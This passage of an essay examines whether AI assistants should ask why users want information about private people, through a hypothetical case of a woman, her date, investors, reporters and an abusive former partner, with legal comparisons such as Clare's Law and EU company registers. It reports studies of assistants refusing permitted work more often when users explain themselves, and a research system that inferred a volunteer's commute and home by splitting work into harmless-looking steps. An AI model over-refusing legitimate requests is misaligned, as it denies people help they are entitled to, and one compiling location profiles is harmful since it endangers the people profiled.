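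A request for Anna's home address seems to meet all of these conditions. A mistake could get her killed, and the model can't identify who is typing. If a good enough story would get the address, her former partner has a reason to keep improving his. Anthropic's own criteria therefore make a strong case for a firm rule on the home addresses of private people.

The case for rules is weaker for the rest of a compilation. Nobody will write a rule about swimming timetables and café reviews, so a person or a model has to use judgment to recognize what they reveal together. Rules are still better than judgment at resisting liars, so an assistant that researches people probably needs both.

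Askell and colleagues distinguish between people whose instructions Claude should follow and people whose interests it should only take into account, such as third parties in the conversation. Anna isn't in the conversation, but the wording doesn't exclude her. They also say that avoiding harm generally takes priority over being helpful, although Claude should weigh the two together rather than use helpfulness only to break ties.

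Anthropic, however, doesn't assume that refusing is safe. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm. This differs from OpenAI's default to inaction when root-level principles conflict, although OpenAI's many examples of bad refusals show that it also worries about excessive caution. Claude might be more helpful than OpenAI's models to Anna's friend with the urgent warning, but also to a former partner pretending to be that friend.

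Anthropic's approach treats purpose mainly as part of being helpful. Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and look for the goal behind it. The person with the date may type "everything," but they want to know whether Anna is who she claims to be. A short answer would serve them better than a long profile with mistakes in it, and would expose less of Anna's life.

### What Anna's four askers would get

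OpenAI's rules are specific enough to predict roughly what should happen when each of the four asks about Anna:

| What the asker writes | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| The bare request, with no reason | Public facts about her work and company, without private details |
| "I'm a reporter looking into her company" | The same limits, with more on customers' complaints |
| "I may invest in her company" | The same limits, with more on her business history |
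| "I have a date with her on Friday" | The same limits, with help confirming her identity |
| The former partner's false claim to have a date with her | The same answer as for the real date |
| The former partner's admission that he wants to hurt her | A refusal |

A stated purpose changes the emphasis of the answer in the middle rows and leads to a refusal in the last row, but it never widens access to private information. The former partner can avoid the refusal by lying about his purpose, but he then gets only an answer that OpenAI considers safe to give to strangers.

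That answer is safe only if the model recognizes that Anna's Thursday evening is private, even though each fact behind it is on a public page. OpenAI's test for the mayor's cell phone was a high expectation of privacy, and the people Chen and colleagues surveyed considered location highly sensitive. A model that thought about it should therefore leave out the café. But it might include the swimming club as a friendly detail about her hobbies, and the former partner could work out the rest himself.

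Claude's answers are harder to predict from its constitution. Askell and colleagues would expect this, since they list lower predictability among the drawbacks of relying on judgment. The reporter might get more from Claude than from ChatGPT on some attempts and less on others.

### Written rules and actual behavior

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 and again in October 2026 that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. CNA reports that the company is exploring new training methods to help them learn its principles. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude and promises to describe the differences in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models.

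In Chen and colleagues' profiling experiment, a system running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 worked out one volunteer's commute and the location of their family home, which OpenAI's privacy rule ought to forbid.

This isn't a fair test of the current rules. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 before it published the October 2025 wording, and the researchers used their own software, which may have divided the work into steps that each looked harmless. ChatGPT might have refused the same request from an ordinary user, but anyone with similar software could attempt the same thing.

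## What purpose checks cost journalists and due-diligence researchers

In the invented example of 1,000 requests, the assumption was that just asking for a reason would lose 15% of honest users. The reporter and the investor looking into Anna could easily be among them, since both may have a legitimate purpose they want to keep private.

### What the reporter needs

The reporter has heard that Anna's company cheats its customers. Before publishing anything, she has several jobs to do:

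- *Confirm identity.* A woman with Anna's name lost a fraud lawsuit in another state, and the reporter has to find out whether she is the same woman.
- *Trace company roles and property.* If Anna also owns her company's main supplier, that may explain where the customers' money went.
- *Find former employees.* They know how the company treated people, and they have less to lose by talking than current staff.
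- *Ask for comment.* Anna should hear the allegations and have a chance to answer them.

Company roles are professional facts. Property records are riskier because they can show where Anna lives, and a list of former employees is riskier because it exposes people who, like her, haven't agreed to any of this. The reporter needs a way to reach Anna for comment, but it doesn't have to be her home address.

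Reporters already use assistants for parts of this work. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, described a 2024 workshop that recommended ChatGPT as a narrow search tool, since its answers are too unreliable to serve as evidence. Online Journalism Blog's *Investigative journalism and ChatGPT* (2024) considers it low-risk to ask for possible sources, because a reporter soon discovers that an invented source doesn't exist. Confusing the two women with Anna's name is more dangerous, because both exist and the same check wouldn't reveal the mistake.

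### Why a reporter might not want to say

Stating a reason can expose a source. Suppose a reporter is researching Anna because Anna's bookkeeper said that Anna keeps two sets of accounts. If the reporter gives that reason, she tells an AI company that her source works in the accounts department, which may have only two people.

AI companies can read what users type. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly described one user's requests, including some to edit status reports on covert operations. OpenAI was looking for misuse and linked the user to Chinese law enforcement, so the case doesn't suggest it would expose a reporter. But a court might order a company to hand over its logs, and some reporters are investigating the AI company itself.

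The searches already give away much of the story. Someone who asks about Anna, her company's accounts and its former bookkeepers reveals little more by adding "news reporting." A purpose check that accepts such a broad answer therefore barely burdens the reporter, but the former partner can give the same answer just as easily. A more specific reason, like those the Florida officer entered, would be easier to check, but a reporter often can't give one without endangering her source.

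Telling the subject about a request would be worse for a journalist than asking her to give a reason. In the British Virgin Islands, people who want to know who owns a company must give a reason and evidence for it. According to Arnifi, a business-services firm, the registrar then notifies the company before disclosing anything. A similar notice would warn Anna that her former partner was looking for her, but it would also give a dishonest company time to destroy its records.

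Another objection is that early research often has no settled purpose. The reporter may look Anna up because of one angry email, which could lead to a story about fraud, a story about weak consumer law or no story at all. A reporter who had to certify one purpose and use the information for nothing else, as buyers of consumer reports do, would have to certify again whenever the story changed.

This seems manageable for an assistant. On the first day, the reporter mostly needs company records and customers' complaints, so "checking a tip about a business" is a true and sufficient purpose. The assistant could wait to ask more until she requests something more sensitive.

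The third objection is that if journalism is an approved reason, someone has to decide who is a journalist. A newspaper reporter can show a press card, but a student or a tenant who blogs about her landlord probably can't. Anna's former partner could also start a newsletter and claim to be a journalist.

How much the definition of "journalist" matters depends on what access it gives. If journalists can obtain home addresses that other people can't, the definition matters a great deal, and an AI company is a poor choice to write it. If the assistant uses the purpose only to focus its answer, a blogger and a newspaper reporter get the same facts, and nobody needs to define the term. Giving verified professionals wider access would make a definition necessary again.

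### When European company registers started asking

The European Union has tried something close to a purpose check on reporters. From 2018 its rules required member states to give the public access to registers of companies' real owners. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down this access on privacy grounds, though it acknowledged that the press and civil society have a legitimate interest in the records.

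Despite that acknowledgment, eight countries immediately suspended public access to their registers, including for journalists, according to Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers*. A year later, Cyprus, Malta and the Netherlands were still turning away journalists who could show a legitimate interest.

In 2025 the anti-corruption group tested the 14 countries that had set up access for people with a legitimate interest. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* gives the results, including these:

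| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Immediate access with an electronic ID |
| Belgium | An answer in under a week |
| Austria and France | Access after around 20 days |
| Spain | Access after about six months, for the group's Spanish branch |
| Ireland | A refusal |
| Hungary | A refusal, after four months |
| Germany | Still no answer about six months later |

Lithuania's form for general access had more than 20 questions, and Finland charged €200. Irish officials said the group hadn't linked the company to convicted people or to assets in high-risk countries, but a reporter often needs the ownership records to find such links.

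Hungarian officials wanted proof of a close link to the company, such as a legal, business or family tie. If Anna's company were Hungarian and her former partner had been her husband, he might have qualified more easily than the reporter.

One organization ran this test, and it campaigns for open registers. It also had staff to fill in the forms, so a freelancer would probably do worse. Some refusals may have been correct. In *Alleged lack of legitimate interest to access Register of Beneficial Owners*, Malta's Ombudsman upheld a refusal because the applicant hadn't given the information needed to show a legitimate interest.

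The EU has since issued a directive that presumes journalists, civil society groups and academics have a legitimate interest if their work relates to money laundering, and lets them search the registers directly without justifying each request. Member states had until July 2026 to adopt these rules. In April, according to The Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation's *Transparency win* (2026), journalists in Malta regained access without having to ask permission every time. Replacing repeated checks of purpose with a single check of identity saves a lot of paperwork, but someone still has to decide who is a journalist.

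Britain lets anyone look at its register of people who control companies without asking why. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the register has never had a legitimate-interest test.

### How the law treats a reporter's purpose

Freedom-of-information laws generally work the same way. People who request records from a US federal agency usually don't have to say why, and the agency bases its decision mainly on the records themselves. A reporter can therefore keep her story secret, but being a reporter won't get her a file that the agency would withhold from everyone else, as the journalists in the *Reporters Committee* case discovered. OpenAI's rule on private information has much the same advantage and drawback.

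Article 85 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. They must exempt journalism from many of the regulation's rules where necessary, and the exemptions vary by country.

In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB*, explained what counts as journalism. The company ran Lexbase, a database where anyone could pay to read Swedish criminal judgments. A man convicted in 2011 asked the company to delete his data, but it did so only later, under its own storage policy. He sued for 300,000 kronor (about €26,000). The company relied on a Swedish certificate that protected the database as free expression.

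The Court held that people process data for journalistic purposes if they meet these conditions:

1. They aim to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public.
2. They follow the profession's ethical rules.
3. They edit the material, or at least publish it under an editorial policy.
4. They verify the facts.

A publisher can qualify for the exemption even if it charges money or publishes online. But Lexbase appeared to do no editing and sold judgments to anyone, so the Court thought it didn't qualify, though it left the Swedish court to check the facts.

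The ruling also helps reporters whose purpose isn't settled yet. The Court said that the exemption can cover the research needed for publication, including personal data that a reporter collects and then leaves out, so she doesn't have to know at the start which facts she will print.

The reporter also doesn't need an official's approval before she starts. If Anna objects, a court can look at what the reporter did, which is much better evidence than what she said she would do. Courts can wait because most harm from journalism can be at least partly repaired. If an assistant waited to see what the former partner did with Anna's address, it might be too late to protect her.

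The AI company probably couldn't claim the exemption itself. It writes profiles for anyone who asks, much as Lexbase sold court judgments to anyone who paid, and it doesn't know whether anyone will publish the results.

In the United States, a law requiring AI companies to check purposes would face a different obstacle, the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down a Vermont law restricting the use of records of what each doctor prescribed. Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies could not sell the records for use in marketing, and drug companies could not use them to market drugs. The law allowed other uses, such as health research and law enforcement.

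The majority held that the law burdened speech based on its content and who was speaking. Vermont therefore had to show at least that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was drawn to achieve it. The state said it was protecting doctors' confidentiality, but pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone for any reason except marketing. The Court also rejected Vermont's comparison of the law to a limit on access to government records, because private businesses already held this information.

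News organizations supported the data companies and, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, told the Court how much journalism now depends on gathering and analyzing data. Reporters have reason to worry about a law that lets the state choose which uses of information are acceptable, even when the use at issue is marketing prescription drugs.

Some purpose rules may still be constitutional after *Sorrell*. The Court suggested that Vermont could have allowed disclosure in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, an approach that sounds more like the FCRA and the DPPA. A similar list of permitted purposes for the open web would be harder to defend, although protecting Anna from a violent man is a stronger interest than protecting doctors from salespeople.

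*Sorrell* would matter only if a legislature imposed purpose checks, not if OpenAI or Anthropic adopted them voluntarily. But the GDPR applies directly to private companies.

### Investors, banks and landlords

People use "due diligence" for several kinds of research, and a question about purpose affects each of them differently.

The investor is checking a business partner, Anna, and wants to know whether she has run other companies, whether any failed and whether former partners have sued her. He loses little by telling the assistant this, and he gets a shorter answer that focuses on her business history and leaves out her swimming. If the assistant finds a bankruptcy, he can ask Anna whether it is hers, and she has a reason to answer because she wants his money.

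A due-diligence researcher might object to stating a purpose if the deal is secret. A company planning a takeover doesn't want its interest in the target's chief executive recorded in another company's logs. Saying "business research" would be enough to focus the assistant's answer without revealing the bid.

A closed list of permitted purposes could exclude investors. The law firm Matheson pointed out that Ireland's rules on company ownership would give some investigative journalists access but exclude people who want to check a company before dealing with or buying it. People who draft such lists tend to focus on crime and overlook ordinary precautions.

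Sanctions and money-laundering checks are different because the law often requires them. Suppose Anna's company opens an account at a new bank, and the bank's software finds that her name matches one on a sanctions list. A compliance officer asks an assistant whether Anna is the woman on the list. Her date of birth would probably answer the question, but the assistant might refuse to give it because it is private. More personal information would protect Anna here, since the bank may freeze her account if it can't tell the two women apart.

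The officer has better sources, though, because the bank can ask Anna for her passport and compare it with the official list. The assistant can explain the list or look for news about the sanctioned woman without compiling anything about Anna. The bank's regulator may also want proof that the bank checked the current list, which a chat answer doesn't provide.

Asking the officer for more detail could lead to a breach of confidentiality. Banks generally must not tell a customer that they have reported her for suspected money laundering, and they must keep such reports confidential. An officer who typed "we reported her last week" into an outside chatbot might break those rules, so "sanctions screening" should be accepted as a sufficient answer.

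Asking users why they want the information can help them most when they are screening employees or tenants. Suppose Anna applies to rent an apartment, and the landlord asks an assistant whether she would be a reliable tenant. The assistant finds the bankruptcy of another woman with the same name, so the landlord rents to someone else and Anna never learns why.

If the landlord had bought a report from a tenant-screening agency, the FCRA's notice and dispute rules would have given the applicant a chance to correct the error. An assistant can't provide notice or a dispute process by writing a better answer, but if the landlord's purpose is clear, it can tell him about those rules.

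The landlord may not know the rules, and he doesn't want to break them by accident. Preventing that is roughly what the purpose check is for, so he is likely to answer honestly. A landlord who knows the rules and wants to avoid them can say he is just curious.

Asking why can also keep unwanted facts out of the answer. If an employer asks for "everything" about an applicant, the assistant might mention her pregnancy or religion. The employer generally can't use either against her, and if he rejects her for another reason, she may suspect that one of them was why.

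In Europe, the GDPR also restricts the handling of data on criminal convictions. LexisNexis summarizes an April 2026 ruling that Hungary broke the regulation by widening access to data on criminal offenses without clear rules on who could see it. If a government needs clear rules, an employer probably has a weak legal basis for asking a chatbot about an applicant's convictions.

The AI company's own risk under the FCRA also rises when it knows a user is screening an applicant, so it would be safest for both the company and the user if the assistant explained the legal route and declined to judge the applicant.

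### Refusals and errors on record

Nobody seems to have counted how often assistants refuse reporters, investigators or compliance staff who ask about a person. The direct evidence consists of anecdotes and one small study.

Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, asked several assistants for his own phone number. Claude refused, even after he said that Matt Novak had once given him the number and he had forgotten it. It would presumably have given the same answer to a stalker and to a reporter who really had lost a contact's number. Gemini also withheld the number but offered two email addresses that Novak had published himself, which is close to ideal for a reporter seeking comment.

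In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues asked Claude and ChatGPT's research tool to profile people who had consented. They told the assistants about the consent and report that the assistants still "often" refused, but they give no refusal rate. The assistants couldn't confirm the consent, so it is hard to call the refusals unreasonable.

The same study gives a rough idea of how a refusal affects a professional's work. For ten volunteers, the researchers' automated system took about 1.5 hours per profile and got 81% of its claims right, while a human analyst took 4.2 hours and got 95% right. A professional working by hand might therefore spend about 2.7 more hours on each profile but make fewer mistakes. The actual time difference is smaller, because someone has to check the automated profile.

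Better evidence comes from other professions, and some of it complicates the case for having assistants ask about purpose. In several experiments, models refused more often when users explained their requests.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the students' authorization and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned authorization more often in sensitive requests, so the researchers also removed the mention from the requests that included it, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authorization with people trying to trick them.

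Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small models of the kind a court might run on its own computers. They asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, with and without an opening statement that the user worked for a national supreme court. The statement raised one model's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0%. Two other models refused almost nothing either way, so asking users who they are need not increase refusals.

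In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused an average of 44% of the requests, even though the researchers had explained who they were. The study didn't test the same requests without that explanation, so it may have made no difference to the refusals.

None of these experiments involved looking people up. Campbell and colleagues used models from 2024, and Kucherenko and colleagues used small ones, so today's leading assistants may behave differently. Still, a company that adds a purpose question should test whether honest answers make its model more likely to refuse, because a reporter who discloses her job might otherwise get less help than one who gives no reason.

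Errors can hurt professionals as much as refusals do. RBC-Ukraine reports that Gemini allegedly gave out a man's personal number as a company's official support line, and that the only known source was an 11-year-old Quora comment. It also reports that ChatGPT gave the exact address where Novak had lived ten years earlier. A reporter who trusted a wrong number or an old address could describe the allegations against Anna to a stranger.

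Blocking a name to protect one person affects everyone who shares it. In 2024 ChatGPT failed when users asked about "David Mayer." ZME Science tried to identify which David Mayer was the reason and found several candidates. A bank trying to clear one of them would have needed a source other than ChatGPT.

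## What purpose checks cost people checking whether a date is safe

A person who has a date with Anna on Friday can say so without exposing a source or a secret deal. But the FCRA and the DPPA don't list dating as a permissible purpose, and they offer no way to tell that person from her former partner.

### What to find out before Friday

Someone checking a date mainly wants to answer three questions:

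- *Is she who she claims to be?* The website of Anna's company shows her name, photograph and job, which the person can compare with her dating profile.
- *Is there a public record of violence?* A court judgment or a news report might mention one.
- *Do her stories agree?* If Anna says she has lived in town for ten years but only moved there last year, it is worth asking her why.

The third question can easily mislead, because Anna's past can look much like a con artist's. She left her old town to escape a violent man, so she may be vague about where she used to live and have few old photographs online.

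Someone checking whether a date is safe doesn't need her home address, because the two are meeting at a restaurant. If she later invites the person home, she will give them the address herself. Her relatives' names might help distinguish her from another woman with the same name, but her photograph and job would usually do that too. Her weekly routine is no use, since the person already knows where she will be on Friday.

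The former partner wants almost exactly the opposite information: Anna's address, her routine and which relatives might accidentally reveal something. He already knows what she looks like and whether she has ever been violent.

The company's website gives the town where Anna works, which is useful to both her date and her former partner, though she has told only her date. A check can avoid revealing the town to the former partner by confirming what the user already knows instead of adding to it, much as the DPPA lets a business confirm details that a customer has supplied. Her date can name the company and ask whether Anna really runs it. Her former partner could guess companies one at a time, but that would be slow and look very odd in a log.

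### The same reason in the same words

Partner abuse is common enough that checking is reasonable. The Office for National Statistics' *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) estimates that about 3.9 million people aged 16 and over, or 7.9%, experienced abuse by a partner or former partner in the year to March 2026. The estimate comes from a household survey, so it includes abuse that nobody reported to the police. UA.News' *9.6% of adults in England and Wales experienced domestic abuse* gives the survey's figure for stalking as 3.9%, or about 1.9 million people. The partner abuse figure covers psychological and economic abuse as well as violence, in relationships of any length, so these figures don't measure how often a first date turns dangerous.

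Abuse figures are also a reason to worry about who is asking. Partner abuse rose significantly from the year before, and ONS traces the rise to former partners. It warns that changes to the questionnaire may have affected the size of the increase. News Anyway's *ONS puts adults hit by domestic abuse, sexual victimisation or stalking* (2026) reports that 25.8% of separated people had experienced at least one of these in the past year, compared with 10.9% of all adults. Some of them presumably separated because of the abuse.

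Suppose the date and the former partner both type, "I'm meeting Anna on Friday and want to know that I'll be safe," and the assistant asks them for proof.

That could easily favor the wrong person. If the assistant wants evidence of a relationship with Anna, her former partner has far more of it than her date does. He has years of photographs and messages, and perhaps an old lease with both their names on it. The date has a week of messages on an app, which anyone could fake and which contain things Anna wrote in private.

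People who are already frightened may have even less evidence to show. Kat Hadjimatheou, a researcher at the University of Essex, studied people who had asked the police about a partner under a British scheme called Clare's Law. *Clare's Law 10 years on* (Hadjimatheou, 2025) found that 41% of applicants had never contacted the police before and 16% had never told anyone about the abuse. An assistant that required a police report or a protection order would turn many of them away.

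Stating the reason can be dangerous if a violent partner reads the user's chat history. Under British government guidance on Clare's Law, police websites should guard against this kind of discovery with instructions for deleting browsing history and a button that switches quickly to another site.

### How Clare's Law works

In 2009 Clare Wood's former partner murdered her in Greater Manchester. He had a history of violence that she didn't know about. Since 2014 every police force in England and Wales has let people ask whether a partner has such a history, and the Home Office's *Domestic Violence Disclosure Scheme* (2023) sets out the procedure.

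Anna has been the subject of every request so far, but she might once have needed to make one. Suppose she lived in England and was still with her violent partner:

1. *Application.* Anna contacts the police in person, by telephone or online. She gives her partner's name, date of birth, addresses and workplace, and explains what worries her. Within 24 hours the police search their databases and assess whether she is in immediate danger.
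2. *Identity check.* Within 10 days an officer meets her to make sure the request is genuine. She shows identification, and the officer warns her that she could face prosecution for malicious lies.
3. *Risk decision.* Within another 10 days the police decide whether there is a concern. They can consider convictions, cases that never went to court, and how he behaves toward her now.
4. *Disclosure test.* The police may tell her something only if it is necessary to protect her or her children from crime, there is reasonable cause to suspect harm, and the intrusion into his privacy is proportionate. They also decide how much to tell her, since she may not need the details of an offense to protect herself.
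5. *Limited disclosure.* An officer tells her, preferably in person, and leaves nothing in writing. The officer asks her to agree to keep the information confidential and use it only for safety. The whole process should take at most 28 days.

If Anna has no papers for the identity check, a social worker or a teacher may be able to confirm who she is. A worried friend can apply for her, but the police may give the information to Anna instead, without telling the friend.

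The outcome depends much more on what the police know about the man than on how well Anna argues her case, so a liar gains little by improving his story. The scheme covers former couples, so Anna's former partner could apply for information about her. He would have to identify himself to a police officer, and he would be asked for her address on the form but not given it. He could learn at most whether she has a history of violence.

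The police also have to consider whether to ask the subject for his account. They must not ask him if doing so would put the applicant at risk, and she can withdraw the application before they contact him. Contacting him might reveal that Anna was planning to leave.

Clare's Law doesn't help much before a first date with a stranger. It applies to people in an "intimate personal relationship," which doesn't have to be sexual or formal, but a first date probably doesn't qualify. Even if the police accepted the application, they might not answer until weeks after the date.

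### What happens to the requests

Hadjimatheou reports that the police received 58,000 applications in 2024. This is one measure of how many people want to check a partner, but it leaves out people who only use a search engine. Applications rose by more than 300% between 2019 and 2025. Some police forces are introducing AI to search their records and draft what officers tell applicants.

Rayo's *Clares Law* cites official figures showing that in the year to March 2024, police made 15,448 disclosures to people who had asked. They made another 9,057 on their own initiative, which they can do when they learn that someone may be in danger. Dividing disclosures by applications wouldn't give a reliable success rate because they cover different periods.

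Police rejected 56% of 20,226 requests between October 2021 and March 2022, according to The Independent's *Thousands of women at risk as police reject over 10,000 background checks*. The National Police Chiefs' Council said police reject requests when there is nothing to reveal about the person. That may explain most of the rejections, but not all of them. In Hadjimatheou's survey, about 5% of respondents said the police had refused them for improper reasons, such as that the relationship was over or that the partner was a police officer. She estimates that this would be almost 3,000 people a year nationally. The estimate is reliable only if her respondents were typical, and she doesn't give their number in her briefing.

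Among people who received information, 82% were satisfied. Many already knew something about their partner's past, and 70% of those still learned something new. Some said the information helped them leave or stop blaming themselves.

The confidentiality agreement protects the subject from gossip, but some applicants felt that they couldn't discuss frightening news with anyone, even a counselor. Hadjimatheou wants the terms relaxed so that applicants can tell a relative or a support worker. In South Australia, where specialist domestic-abuse workers share the job with the police, 99% of clients were satisfied and none reported feeling frightened or alone. This suggests that the rules on use can be loosened while keeping the identity check and the police's decision about risk.

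Delays can be dangerous too. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the police, examined three applications to one force that ran past 28 days. Its *Recommendation* (2025) reports that all three women became victims of crimes during that time, including assault and serious sexual assault. The IOPC doesn't claim that a faster answer would have prevented the crimes, but it told the force to start putting the most urgent cases first. In *Domestic Abuse* (2026), Home Office minister Fleet acknowledged in May 2026 that forces still apply the scheme inconsistently.

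### When nothing comes back

The IOPC's *Response to request for a domestic violence disclosure check* (2020) describes the case of a woman who asked Wiltshire Police about her partner in November 2018 and gave them the wrong date of birth for him. Staff searched the national computer, found no match and asked her to confirm the details, which she did. They told her there were no concerns. A month later he assaulted her at a hotel and seriously injured her.

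He had a documented history of domestic abuse, and further checks should have found it. The force now meets every applicant, even if the first search finds no match, so that staff can ask more about the person.

IOPC's *Gross misconduct proven for former Wiltshire Police researcher* (2025) describes a worse failure at the same force. Gavin Hudson told some applicants there was nothing on file when he hadn't checked any police system. One application, made on a woman's behalf in 2022, concerned a man with a warning marker on the register of violent and sexual offenders. Hudson didn't research it, and the following year the man stabbed her several times. Many of the women affected told investigators that they would have ended their relationships if they had known.

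Automated searches might have prevented Hudson's failures, because a program doesn't skip a search out of laziness. They wouldn't necessarily have helped the woman with the wrong date of birth, because an automated search using that date could also miss the man's records.

Even a thorough police search misses some abuse. In *Fact-finding decisions to the Police National Database*, Hadden, a barrister campaigning for reform, complains that when family courts find that someone committed abuse, the finding usually stays in the court file. A new partner who asks the police may never hear of it. Many victims also never go to the police, and in the year to March 2026 prosecutors in England and Wales secured only 44,688 convictions in domestic-abuse cases. The survey counted 4.7 million victims of domestic abuse, including abuse by relatives. ONS warns against comparing the two numbers directly,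 but the gap is so large that many abusers must have no conviction.

An assistant that searches only the open web has less information than the police do. If it replies "I found no record of violence," that may be true and still leave the user worse informed, because they now think somebody has checked. The Home Office tells police to explain that having nothing to disclose doesn't mean there is no risk. The warning is a good one, but someone hoping to hear that a new partner is safe may pay little attention to it.

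The opposite mistake is matching a record to the wrong person. Suppose another woman with Anna's name has an assault conviction. Anna's date finds it and cancels, and Anna never learns why. The FCRA's dispute rules don't help her, because they don't apply to someone who cancels a date.

When a first search under Clare's Law finds nothing, the police ask the applicant for a photograph, previous addresses, or a description of tattoos and birthmarks. These details help the police identify the right person. A check can therefore use quite a lot of personal information without giving any to the applicant.

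### Which mistake is worse

A refusal can leave a family unaware of a partner's violent past. Hilary Stinchcombe told The Independent that her family had asked the police about Christopher Boon, the partner of her daughter Laura Mortimer, and that the police had wrongly replied that only the victim could apply. In 2018 Boon killed Mortimer and Stinchcombe's 11-year-old granddaughter. He had previously received a suspended sentence for assaulting an earlier partner and her mother. Stinchcombe says she would never have let him near the children if she had known about his past.

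Disclosing a fact that should have been withheld can also put someone in serious danger. In 2024 Staffordshire Police served an alleged abuser with an emergency notice meant to protect the victim. The notice included the victim's current address, which the alleged abuser hadn't known, according to *Action taken against Staffordshire Police after victim's address wrongly disclosed*, a statement from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator. The victim had already moved several times to escape and now feared having to move the family again.

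For an assistant asked about Anna, the possible mistakes look like this:

| Mistake | Who suffers | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to look for a record of violence | The person with the date | Meeting in public, telling a friend, or searching elsewhere |
| Reporting no record when one exists | The person with the date | The same precautions, if they still take them |
| Reporting another woman's record | Anna, and the date to a lesser extent | Asking Anna about it |
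| Giving her location to her former partner | Anna | Very little once he has it |

Before a first date, a background check that wrongly comes back clean may well be worse than a refusal to run one. Someone who gets no answer will probably still meet their date in a busy restaurant, whereas someone who thinks the date has passed a check might accept a lift home. A refusal is more serious later in a relationship, because meeting in public doesn't protect you from someone you live with.

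The harm done by a refusal also depends on which fact is requested. If an assistant refuses to give out Anna's address, her date loses almost nothing, and the refusal could save Anna's life. If it refuses to check whether Anna has a violent record, the date could be seriously harmed, while her former partner would gain little from the answer. A purpose check that applies equally to both facts is too strict about the record and too lenient about the address.

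### Checks that don't ask why

Anyone can search sex-offender registries in the United States online without explaining why, though people who use them to harass someone can face penalties. A frightened person doesn't have to prove anything, which is a real advantage over Clare's Law. But the penalties protect the people listed only after someone has misused the information, and only if those people can find out who did it. That would be a heavy burden for somebody in Anna's position. She isn't on a registry, because registries list only people with a relevant offense, but a user could ask an AI assistant to profile anyone.

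Garbo, a nonprofit founded by Kathryn Kosmides, offered background checks that limited what a search returned, not who could run one. Match Group, which owns Tinder and several other dating services, invested in Garbo after reporters and members of Congress criticized the company's screening. ProPublica's *Tinder and OkCupid Could Soon Let You Background Check Your Date* quotes a Match Group spokesperson's earlier admission that there were "definitely registered sex offenders" on its free services.

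From 2022, Tinder users could go from the app's safety center to Garbo and enter information about themselves and their match. IAPP's *Tinder to add background check feature for prospective dates* (2022) says Garbo could return arrest records and convictions for certain crimes. This gave someone with a date an answer to the second of the three questions. A stalker got the same answer, but it wouldn't tell him where to wait for the person he was stalking, so asking about purpose hardly matters for this kind of check.

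An arrest record can still mislead, because an arrest doesn't show that someone is guilty, and a person who hit back at an abuser may have a record too. A search of arrests and convictions also misses anything that nobody reported, so a clean result from Garbo, like one from the police, didn't show that a date was safe.

Garbo closed its consumer service in 2023. Engadget's *Tinder is losing the tool it uses for background checks* quotes Kosmides complaining that most technology companies "just see trust and safety as good PR." Garbo itself ended the partnership with Match Group, according to a correction to Global Dating Insights' *Garbo Ends Partnership with Match Group*. Kosmides also blamed a lack of support from online platforms, and harassment and threats from their users, according to Global Dating Insights' *Tinder’s Background Check Partner Shuts Down*. These reasons explain why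 the service was hard to keep running, but they don't show how many dangerous dates it helped people avoid.

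## Whether asking matters when the information is available elsewhere

Tinder users who can no longer run a Garbo check can still type a match's name into a search engine, and so can anyone an AI assistant turns away. This suggests an argument against asking people why they want information:

1. The facts about Anna are already public.
2. Someone the assistant refuses can get them from a search engine or a people-search site.
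3. Refusing therefore prevents little harm, but it denies real help to honest people.
4. So there is no point in asking why.

The argument depends on counterfactual availability, the extent to which the asker could get the same information without the assistant. It is often right. Refusing to name Anna's company doesn't protect her when the company's website shows her photograph. But availability varies with the fact and with who is looking for it.

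### Public records that were hard to find

A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group once asked the FBI for Charles Medico's rap sheet, its list of his arrests, charges and convictions. A state commission had said that organized crime dominated his family's company, which had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The journalists asked only for entries that were already "matters of public record."

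In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the FBI could withhold a rap sheet. The government said it was protecting "practical obscurity", meaning that anyone may see the scattered records but few people will go to the trouble of finding them. The Court noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries, even though the individual arrests and convictions were public events. It also pointed out that a computer can store information until a person is 80, when everyone would otherwise have forgotten it.

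The Court added that if these summaries were freely available, nobody would need the Freedom of Information Act to get them. That reasoning applies only partly to an assistant. The journalists went to court for the rap sheet, so they can't have had an easier way to get it, but someone who asks a chatbot may just be saving a few minutes.

A more serious difficulty is that practical obscurity lasts only as long as compiling information about a person is hard. Once software can profile a stranger for a few dollars, an AI company can argue that there is no obscurity left to protect. But that is a poor excuse for compiling a profile if the company's own product made it easy.

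The decision undermines the first premise, because a compilation can deserve protection that its parts don't. But it doesn't support asking about purpose, because the requester's reason doesn't matter under freedom-of-information law. If the journalists could get Medico's rap sheet, so could a landlord, an employer or a neighbor who wanted to confirm a suspicion. The Court couldn't make the file available only to reporters, so it withheld it from the public altogether.

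Congress had meanwhile authorized the release of rap sheets to banks, licensing officials, and the securities and nuclear industries. The same file was therefore subject to two rules, one for the public that ignored the requester's purpose and another that allowed release to a short list of approved recipients, and the reporters could not obtain it under either.

### Finding an address and finding the right Anna

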